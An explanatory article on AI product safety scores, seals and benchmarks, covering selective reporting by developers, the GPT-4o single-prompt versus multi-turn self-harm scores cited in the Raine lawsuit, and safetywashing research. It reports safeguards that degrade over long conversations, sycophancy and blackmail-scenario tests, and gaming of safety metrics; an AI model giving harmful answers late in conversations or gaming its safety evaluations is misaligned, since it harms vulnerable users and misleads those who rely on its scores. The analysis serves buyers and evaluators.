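# Safety scores, ratings and seals for AI products, and what happens to them when they are used as marketing

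## What a safety score can tell a buyer

A safety score is a number or grade presented as a measure of how safely an artificial intelligence (AI) model or product behaves. The model is the trained program that produces the answers, and the product is what a company builds around it and sells, such as a chatbot, a tutoring app or a talking toy. Developers quote safety scores when they sell their systems, and outside bodies add their own ratings, certificates and logos, many of them meant for parents or company purchasing departments. All of these address an old commercial problem, which is that the seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does, and the buyer has no easy way to find out what the seller knows.

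### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can see the colour of a shirt in the shop, and they can judge a restaurant meal once they eat it. With a third group, called credence goods, they cannot be sure of the quality even after use. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of product information, gives the example of a driver whose brakes wear out early and who cannot easily tell whether the car was at fault. Similarly, a hospital patient with a bad outcome cannot easily tell whether the medical staff were at fault. Experience helps even less with things that people buy once or twice in a lifetime.

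Buyers mostly can't judge the safety of an AI product by trying it. A parent can learn in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes clearly and answers quickly, but dangerous behaviour may be too rare to show up in that time. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A parent who tries fifty conversations before handing it to a child has a 99.5% chance of seeing no harmful advice, while a company that hosts a million conversations a day has about a hundred failures daily in its own records. Some failures are also hard for users to recognise, since bad medical advice can be fluent and polite.

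Scores for general-purpose models may also not apply to a buyer's particular use. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Claims About AI* that developers rarely test these models for one particular use. They test for broad, abstract skills and assume that the results apply to specific uses. A school that wants to know how a model behaves with twelve-year-olds may find that none of the many published scores measure this.

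### A market in which nobody can see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of what this ignorance does to a market. Its example is used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out badly. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a buyer can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on offer then drops, buyers lower their bids, and the owners of the next-best cars pull out as well.

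Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At a price of 0.75, the better of those cars are withdrawn too, and the average car left is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. In general, at a price *p* the average quality is *p*/2, and the average car is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. When buyers and sellers have the same information, the trade does take place, and Akerlof put the gain at half a unit per car, provided the buyers have enough money.

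Akerlof's calculation has no certifier, but one is easy to add. Suppose an honest inspector marks every car of quality above 1. Marked cars have an average quality of 1.5 and are worth 2.25 to a buyer, while even the best of them is worth only 2 to its owner, so they all sell at any price between 2 and 2.25. The unmarked cars still don't sell. A mark with only two grades is therefore enough to get the better half of the cars sold, as long as buyers can believe it.

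A developer that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more for it if buyers can't tell its product from a careless rival's. As Akerlof observed, good quality in such a market mostly rewards sellers as a group, by raising the average quality, and only slightly rewards the seller who paid for it. Careless sellers also benefit from the reputation that others have built. The market for AI products has not collapsed, and Akerlof's model gives little reason to expect that it will, because people buy chatbots for qualities they can see.

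Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and the licensing of professions as market remedies, and Dranove and Jin explain why each leaves gaps. Warranties tend to cover outright breakdown, and they are uncommon where customers cannot judge quality even afterwards. Licensing is usually based on what goes into a service, such as staff training, rather than on the results. A brand rests on past experience, which the buyer of a credence good lacks. These gaps make it appealing to have an outsider measure many products in the same way and publish the results. In the United States this practice goes back at least to 1894, when fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and gave makers of good ones a way to distinguish their products.

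### Scores, ratings, certifications and seals

Four kinds of claim reach the buyers of AI products, and they differ in who makes the claim and who checks it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare AI models. When a developer publishes its own model's score from a test it ran itself, the same company makes the claim and checks it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes testing, which produces information about a product's characteristics, from attestation, in which somebody states that the product meets a set of requirements and takes responsibility for that statement. A benchmark score alone is only a test result, and doesn't state that the model meets any requirements. A developer can attest to its own product through a supplier's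 declaration of conformity, but Carnahan and Phelps describe this as an arrangement for cases where little is at stake, or where the law can punish a false declaration or get the product off the market.

Marketing tends to claim more than a score supports. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a capability benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. In their analysis, a high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives little support to the claim that the model reasons like a graduate scientist, which is how some developers have presented such scores. They recommend asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match, and they intend this approach for claims about risk as well. When a safety claim doesn't match the test, people can end up relying on an unsafe system.

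A rating is a graded judgement of a product that an outside body publishes, whether or not the maker asked for it. The outside body both makes the claim and checks it. These bodies differ in what they rate and in whether they need cooperation from those they rate. The magazine *Consumer Reports* evaluates consumer products. *U.S. News & World Report* can rank universities from public information without their agreement. Dranove and Jin note that the Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals, needs data from the hospitals themselves. A hospital that expects a poor grade therefore has a reason to withhold its data.

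Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a written standard. The seller normally requests it, but the certifier must be independent of the seller. Certifiers may use laboratory reports as evidence, and Carnahan and Phelps count manufacturers' in-house laboratories among those that carry out tests. They also describe certificates for management systems, which cover how a company runs itself but not how any particular product behaves. A buyer who reads "certified" on an AI company's website needs to know whether the certificate covers the product or the company's management system. The phrase "ISO certified" can also confuse buyers, because the International Organization for Standardization writes standards but does not issue certificates, according to its *Conformity assessment* page. Some other firm issued the certificate, and a separate process called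 accreditation is meant to check whether such firms are competent.

A seal is a logo that a product may display under the terms of a certification or membership programme. The seller displays a mark that belongs to somebody else, and the U.S. Code includes this in its definition of a certification mark, which is "used by a person other than its owner". *Certification mark applications*, the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's guide for applicants, gives the example of a dishwasher with two logos. The LG logo identifies the manufacturer, while the Energy Star logo belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency and means that the dishwasher has met the agency's efficiency standard. Under the trademark office's rules, the owner of a certification mark may not make or sell the goods it certifies and must control who uses the mark. A collective mark is legally different because it identifies the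 members of an organisation that has its own admission standards, but the two kinds of mark can look exactly alike on a phone screen.

### When a score is informative

A score or seal is informative if it changes what a well-informed buyer should believe about a product's safety. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For a seal it reads:

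P(safe | seal) = P(seal | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(seal | safe) × P(safe) + P(seal | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

P(safe | seal) is the probability that a product is safe, given that it carries the seal. The other terms follow the same pattern.

Suppose a market has 100 products, half of them safe, and a certifier passes 90% of the safe products and 30% of the unsafe ones. The seal then goes on 45 safe products and 15 unsafe ones, so a sealed product has a 75% chance of being safe (45/60), compared with 50% for a product chosen without looking at the label. A missing seal is also informative, because only 5 of the 40 products without one are safe, or 12.5%.

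Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Suppose gaming lifts the pass rate of unsafe products from 30% to 80%, while the pass rate of safe products stays the same. The seal is now on 45 safe products and 40 unsafe ones, so the probability that a sealed product is safe falls to 45/85, or about 53%. That is barely better than the 50% probability with no seal at all.

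Buyers who know about the gaming will largely ignore the seal and lose little. The harm falls on buyers who don't know. They still believe the 75% figure because the logo looks the same as it did last year, but the number of unsafe products carrying the logo has risen from 15 to 40.

In the formula, how much a buyer learns from the seal depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. The ratio starts at 3 (90% against 30%), and gaming lowers it to 1.125. At a ratio of exactly 1, a buyer learns nothing from the seal, however demanding the test may look. Likewise, a buyer learns nothing from a score of 98 out of 100 if unsafe products reach it as often as safe ones do.

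The most useful thing to know about a seal is how often unsafe products get it. If the certifier in the original example stopped failing any safe products, the chance that a sealed product is safe would rise only from 75% to about 77%. If it instead cut the pass rate of unsafe products from 30% to 10%, that chance would rise to 90%. The pass rate of unsafe products is also the hardest thing to find out, because somebody has to discover afterwards which products were unsafe. The chance also depends on how many products in the market are safe. If only one in ten is, a product with the original seal, before any gaming, has a 25% chance of being safe.

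The fall from 75% to 53% is an example of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in 1975 about money supply statistics. The popular wording comes from Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of the auditing of British universities, and is quoted here from the entry on *Goodhart's Law* by FORRT, a network for teaching open research practices. The law is rather too strong, since the gamed seal in the example still carries a little information. How much information a real seal loses depends on how cheaply sellers can raise a score without making anything safer, which economists have modelled formally.

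### Four questions for any scheme

Buyers will rarely find the two pass rates on a label, so they have to estimate them indirectly by asking what the tests cover, who pays, who can fail, and what happens after a failure.

The answer to the first question determines what "safe" means in the formula. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and a standard that covers only the cord. A pot can truly meet that standard and still have a dangerous heating element. For an AI product, the equivalent would be testing whether a chatbot refuses blunt requests for dangerous instructions, then quoting the result to parents who are worried about something else, such as a child who confides in it every night.

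How a certifier is paid can affect how often unsafe products pass. Sellers often pay for their own certification, and Dranove and Jin warn of a conflict of interest when the certifier has financial ties to the sellers. A fee doesn't prove that a test is lax, since someone has to pay for the work, but it does give the certifier a reason to keep its customers.

If every product that enters a scheme gets the seal, either all the entrants were safe or the test cannot distinguish safe products from unsafe ones, in which case the ratio is 1. A published list of failures would help a buyer decide between these explanations. In a voluntary scheme, however, a product without a seal may have failed or may never have applied. A rating body that doesn't need the maker's permission can avoid this problem by grading products whose makers would rather stay out.

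What follows a failure depends largely on whether anyone checks the product again after it first passes. The certifiers that approve radio transmitters for the US Federal Communications Commission have to take samples of certified devices from suppliers or the marketplace, retest them, and report every year on what they did about those that fell short. Carnahan and Phelps call such repeated checks surveillance, and in some certification programmes they are optional. They matter more for AI products than for most goods, because a developer can replace the model behind an app overnight and leave the logo on its page. Without later checks, the certificate then refers to a product that is no longer sold.

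## How developers choose and present safety scores

A developer tests a model many times before release and publishes only some of the results. Staff choose the tests, the results to publish, and the other models to show for comparison. Someone then summarizes the numbers in a sentence for customers. Even if each choice is reasonable on its own, buyers can learn much less from that sentence than they might think.

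Developers publish results mainly in launch announcements and system cards. A launch announcement is a blog post or press release for a general audience. A system card is a longer, more technical document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release. Safety scores mostly appear in system cards.

### What launch announcements show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements for 139 model releases in 2025 from eleven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers recorded by hand the 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements and sorted them by what their creators claimed they measure. The announcements for 27 of the releases mentioned no benchmarks.

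None of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements dealt with bias, potential harms or safety. For example, none tested resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. The closest was probably SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy that was among the fifteen most popular benchmarks and might count under a broad definition of safety.

The study shows that developers leave safety test results out of their announcements, which are what most customers see. It excluded system cards, so it does not show that developers skip the tests. Someone who reads only the announcements can compare several models on mathematics but not on any safety benchmark.

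Even capability scores are hard to compare, because two developers can each publish a dozen and have hardly any tests in common. Each of 146 benchmarks, or 63.2% of the total, was used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in just one release. The most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

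Developers also describe the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents it as a test of writing code, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Changing a test's label is one way a developer can turn a narrow result into a broad claim without altering the score.

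Developers increasingly write their own tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and used on its own models, just over half of them from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company that knows how its product fails may well write a better test than an outsider. But it also decides what to ask and what counts as a pass, and a buyer can't easily tell whether it left out questions its model gets wrong.

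A developer can even choose which model to test for each score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Anyone who sees those scores listed under one product name will assume they came from one model. Branford and Kraft also describe how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the test, kept the funding secret until the launch, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Both cases involve capability benchmarks, but a developer could do the same with a safety test.

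### What people in the industry do with the scores

People who work with AI models seem to rely less on published scores than marketing does. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. All found benchmarks useful for comparing models, but few in product or policy work would base an important decision on a good score alone.

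Bad scores carried more weight than good ones. One interviewee described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project, whereas a good result only meant that a model could go on to further checks. But a software developer said he had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark. Another interviewee, whose job was building safety benchmarks, said he got very nervous when colleagues took a score to mean that a model was ready. Advertising, by contrast, presents a high score as a reason to buy.

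The same safety specialist did not find public benchmarks useful in his own work. His company defined safety by its own policies, and no outside test could check whether a model followed them. If that is common, two companies that both report a 95% safety score may be measuring different things.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, asked people who create safety benchmarks similar questions. Those in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own systems. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One interviewee said he didn't know whether anybody had adopted the benchmark he had released. Only one of the interviewees regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it.

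One interviewee, with more than ten years of evaluation experience, said companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He was unclear what a good or bad result led to, apart from letting a company say its product was okay. Another interviewee worried that such tests could give developers a false sense of safety.

Li and colleagues interviewed only five people, whom they found through their professional networks and social media. The remark about public relations is one person's impression and doesn't show how many companies behave that way. The finding that companies build their own tests is firmer, because Hardy and colleagues heard much the same from a larger group a year earlier. The people who know a product best therefore rely largely on evidence that buyers never see.

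### Two scores for GPT-4o

The case of GPT-4o shows how much a safety score can depend on how the developer runs the test. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on this model. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, relies on two scores from the system card for GPT-5, a later model. OpenAI published that card on 7 August, almost four months after Adam's death.

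According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% in the category "self-harm/instructions" when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, each a harmful request that the model answered once. It scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with several rounds of messages and replies in the same conversation.

The family argues that the first test bore little resemblance to how people used the product. Their lawyers write that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, in which users are most vulnerable. They allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. In their view, OpenAI created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed a danger in the product. The original complaint already contained that passage, as *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) noted on the day the parents filed it.

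OpenAI confirmed part of the technical argument the same day. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, it explained, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The family's lawyers treat the post as an admission that OpenAI had been hiding the problem, but OpenAI said only that it had learned this "over time", without saying when.

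OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court in November that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that, by his own account, he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It did not discuss the two test scores in that statement. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

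The argument over causation is separate from the argument over testing. A chatbot could recommend help a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer later, and a test that mostly covered first replies would miss it. The litigation has since grown. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI reported that a California court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026.

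The family's reading of the scores is weak because their lawyers infer from a 2025 document how OpenAI tested a model it launched in May 2024. They write only that the card "suggests" almost complete reliance on single prompts, and OpenAI may have run other tests at the time that don't appear in the later table of scores.

Second, the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 73.5%. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that it introduced a harder test set, Production Benchmarks, because its older tests were close to saturation, the point at which most models score near the top and a test no longer separates them. OpenAI modelled the new set on challenging conversations from actual use. If the 73.5% comes from an early version of this set, which seems likely, then GPT-4o faced both longer conversations and harder cases, and nobody can tell from the two scores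 how much each contributed to the drop.

For the same reason, the 73.5% score doesn't mean that GPT-4o mishandled a quarter of everyday conversations about self-harm. The 100% score was no better a guide to everyday use, and it could easily have reassured a parent who didn't know that each conversation in that test was one message long.

### From test results to a headline

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had improved ChatGPT's handling of distressed users. It wrote in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, and that the update had produced 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour.

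The scores in OpenAI's addendum show that the improvement varied by test. They run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model passed every case. On a mental health test, the August version of the model scored 0.273 and the October version 0.926, so the failure rate fell by about 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. Failures fell by 95% on a test of emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and by 47% and 44% on the two self-harm tests.

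None of these four figures lies between 65 and 80%, so the headline presumably rests on other measurements. The Decoder reported another range from the same announcements, with GPT-5 giving 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. Outside experts had reviewed more than 1,800 responses. All of these numbers may be correct, since they come from different tests and comparisons, but a company with several figures can choose which one to emphasize to customers.

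OpenAI also noted that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when it launched the August model. It created them later and ran them on the older version. For about seven weeks, ChatGPT's default model would have failed nearly three quarters of the cases on one of these tests. A buyer who studied every score published in August would have found none for mental health.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it published Production Benchmarks scores for what appear to be the same August and October versions. Some of them had changed:

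| Test | August version, in the October addendum | October version, in the October addendum | August version, in the GPT-5.1 card | October version, in the GPT-5.1 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.943 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0.251 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.986 |

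The large improvements in mental health and emotional reliance remain, but the improvement on self-harm intent is gone because both versions now have the same score. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in the test cases, since OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. A buyer shouldn't read much into a gap of five or six points between two of these models.

The GPT-5.1 card also shows that scores on the mental health test varied widely between ChatGPT's models. The default was the faster "instant" version of GPT-5. The "thinking" version, which reasons longer before it answers, scored only 0.466. Its successor scored 0.684, still far below the October default model. The new instant model scored 0.883, somewhat lower than the one it replaced. Someone who heard that "ChatGPT" had become much safer in October would need to know whether the claim covered the model they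 were using.

### The launches of 2026

OpenAI changed the test again for GPT-5.3 Instant, launched in March 2026. It replaced prepared conversations on three sensitive subjects with what it calls dynamic evaluations, in which a simulated user talks with the model at length and tries to draw out a bad answer. This is closer to the situation in the Raine complaint than a single prompt is. In OpenAI's published results, the new model scored higher than GPT-5.2 Instant on emotional reliance (0.992, up from 0.952) but lower on mental health (0.985, down from 1.000) and self-harm (0.911, down from 0.920).

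OpenAI added that it had monitored the model in online experiments (trials in live use) and had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It promised to investigate the differences between these results and those of its laboratory tests. This disclosure is useful because readers learn that the laboratory score may not predict what happens in use.

A score of 0.911 also depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI's standard tests score only the last reply in a conversation. In the dynamic tests, OpenAI says, the score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with its policies. If each reply in a ten-reply conversation independently had a 91.1% chance of complying, the chance that all ten complied would be 0.911 to the tenth power, or about 39%. The true share of fully compliant conversations is probably higher, because bad replies are likely to cluster in certain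 conversations. The published score doesn't show how often every reply in a conversation complies, which a parent would want to know.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking, also launched in 2026, performs about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking, with statistically significant improvements on self-harm and on requests about non-violent illegal activity. This modest claim is much closer to the test results than the October headline was. OpenAI also says that the error rates do not represent average use, because it built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly.

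Choosing cases this way can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally safe models each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester gives both models only the requests that the first one failed, the first will score 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI's method is surely less extreme, and a model doesn't give the same answer every time, so the real effect should be much smaller. It is still a reason for caution when a developer compares a new model with the one whose failures were used to choose the questions.

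Better tests have not eliminated the underlying problem. Almost nine months after OpenAI first wrote publicly about safeguards that weaken in long conversations, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described further work on recognising risk that emerges gradually.

### Comparison with rivals, and the case for publishing

In these safety results, OpenAI compares its new models with its own earlier ones, so a buyer can learn whether ChatGPT has improved but not whether a competitor's chatbot is safer. A rival could not add its own score to the table without the test conversations, and even then OpenAI would be grading the rival's model against OpenAI's policies.

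OpenAI would have a reason to keep the conversations private. One of the benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed said that a test prompt is valid only while nobody else has seen it, because published prompts soon end up in training data. A developer therefore has to choose between publishing a test so that others can repeat it and keeping it secret so that it stays valid. A company that sells access to many developers' models could partly avoid this problem by running one undisclosed test on all of them and ranking the results. This would give buyers the comparison they now lack, but they would have to trust a seller to rank the products it sells, and the top-ranked model could still be unsafe for a particular use.

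Despite these problems, buyers are better off when developers publish their scores. The Raine family's lawyers could make their argument about testing because OpenAI had published both figures for GPT-4o in its system card. Outsiders know about the 0.273 score on mental health because OpenAI published that too. They can also see that one improvement later vanished, but only because OpenAI published the scores twice. An interviewee in Li and colleagues' study hoped that independent safety benchmarks could hold developers accountable in the same way.

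Publishing safety scores could also encourage competition. When several developers report the same capability benchmark, each has a public score to beat, and a shared safety benchmark might have the same effect. Baack and colleagues found no such safety benchmark in the launch announcements of 2025, so developers had little to gain with customers from a better result.

When publication is voluntary, however, a developer that designs a harder test and reports a poor result gives its critics, and perhaps a plaintiff's lawyers, something to quote. It could avoid this by not running the test. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o only with single prompts, the public would have seen the 100% score but not the 73.5%.

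## What safety benchmarks measure

OpenAI tested GPT-4o using the same procedure as most safety benchmarks. A tester sends the model a set of prompts, a judge labels each answer as acceptable or not, and the score is the share of acceptable answers. A company can follow this procedure honestly and still get a score that measures something other than safety.

### Prompts, judges and pass rates

*AILuminate* (2025) describes how MLCommons, an industry consortium, built and scores its benchmark of the same name. The designers began with a written standard that lists the hazards to test and explains what counts as a violation. They then assembled prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Several language models trained for the job label each answer as violating or non-violating, and people check a small percentage of the answers. The designers convert the results into an overall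 grade and a grade for each hazard.

Testers use language models to judge answers because paying people to read them all would be slow and expensive. These judges make mistakes, which matter most when the tested model rarely fails. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. A judge that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones will flag 16 harmful answers and about 29 harmless ones. The published pass rate will be 95.5% instead of 98%, and nearly two thirds of the flagged answers will be harmless.

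Real judges can do worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of such judges against 6,442 human-checked samples. When someone was trying to break through a model's safeguards, the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip.

The scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and flags the unsafe ones. The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five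 of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies of benchmarks and lists problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check the common suspicion that safety benchmarks really measure capability, meaning how much a model knows and how well it reasons.

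They started with the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by adjusting each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the twelve results that spreads the models out as much as possible. That sum is the model's capability score:

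capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's adjusted result on the first benchmark, w₁ is the weight of that benchmark, and so on. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so models that did well on one capability benchmark tended to do well on the others.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For example, with five models, swapping the top two and the bottom two gives a correlation of 0.8. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. The researchers treated any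 correlation below 0.4 as low.

The table gives their results for some of the safety benchmarks, all adjusted so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.812 |
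| Discrim-Eval | Treat demographic groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.332 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resist prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.875 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and advertise a better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, which means presenting something else, such as general capability gains, as safety progress. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. In that version the passage contains the answer, and BBQ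 includes it as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that were meant to reveal bias. Scores on that version had a correlation of 0.768 with capability.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would have one too. WMDP's strongly negative correlation is almost unavoidable, because a model that knows more biology gets a lower score.

A benchmark's result can depend on the formula used to calculate it. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When Ren and colleagues measured it in chat models with the Brier score, a standard formula, the results had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 when they used root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so an accurate model can beat a better calibrated one.

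### When capability makes a model safer

Capability can make a model safer. A parent who asks about the right dose of a medicine is better off with a model that knows the answer, and a test that rewards such knowledge will favour capable models. Ren and colleagues accept that capability improves some properties, including truthfulness, but argue that overall risk may not fall, because the same gains make a model more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

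The correlations also depend on which models the researchers included. The commenter shash42 raised this problem in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety work on them, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing to improve safety. A co-author agreed that the correlations don't show causation, and added that they might not hold for later models or new safety techniques.

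Tests of newer models provide little evidence that more capable models are generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's quality and its safety. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their resistance to jailbreaks and found a correlation of 0.08 for 21 models and 0.34 for 41. The correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40. These estimates are imprecise and vary with the choice of models.

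A high correlation with capability makes a safety score less useful to a buyer, mainly because launch announcements already contain plenty of capability scores that put the models in nearly the same order. This may be less true when the buyer is choosing between two leading models. Ren and colleagues' sample ran from a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to large ones such as Mixtral 8x22B. Across such a wide range, the correlation can be high even if the order of the top few models on safety is unrelated to capability.

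### One name, several tests

A safety benchmark might measure capability, or something else, by mistake. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared the rankings. They adapted a principle from the social sciences: two tests of bias should rank models in a similar order, and a test of something else should rank them differently. They left out four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended on the format of the questions.

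Scores on capability benchmarks for the same subject were fairly consistently correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks often were not. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability scores than to scores on other tests of the same concept.

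BBQ's accuracy score can reflect a model's reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. Across the models in the study, this score correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

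Test format also affected how much benchmarks agreed. Some benchmarks use multiple choice, while others ask for free answers that a language model marks. In a statistical analysis of format and concept, sharing a format had about twice as large an effect on agreement as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between tests as proof that they are badly made, because a concept such as bias may have several separate parts. That seems right, but a buyer who sees a single number labelled "bias" still can't tell which part it covers.

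A model's results can differ greatly from one benchmark to another. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three of the agent benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising harmless records, getting only 4% of them right. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

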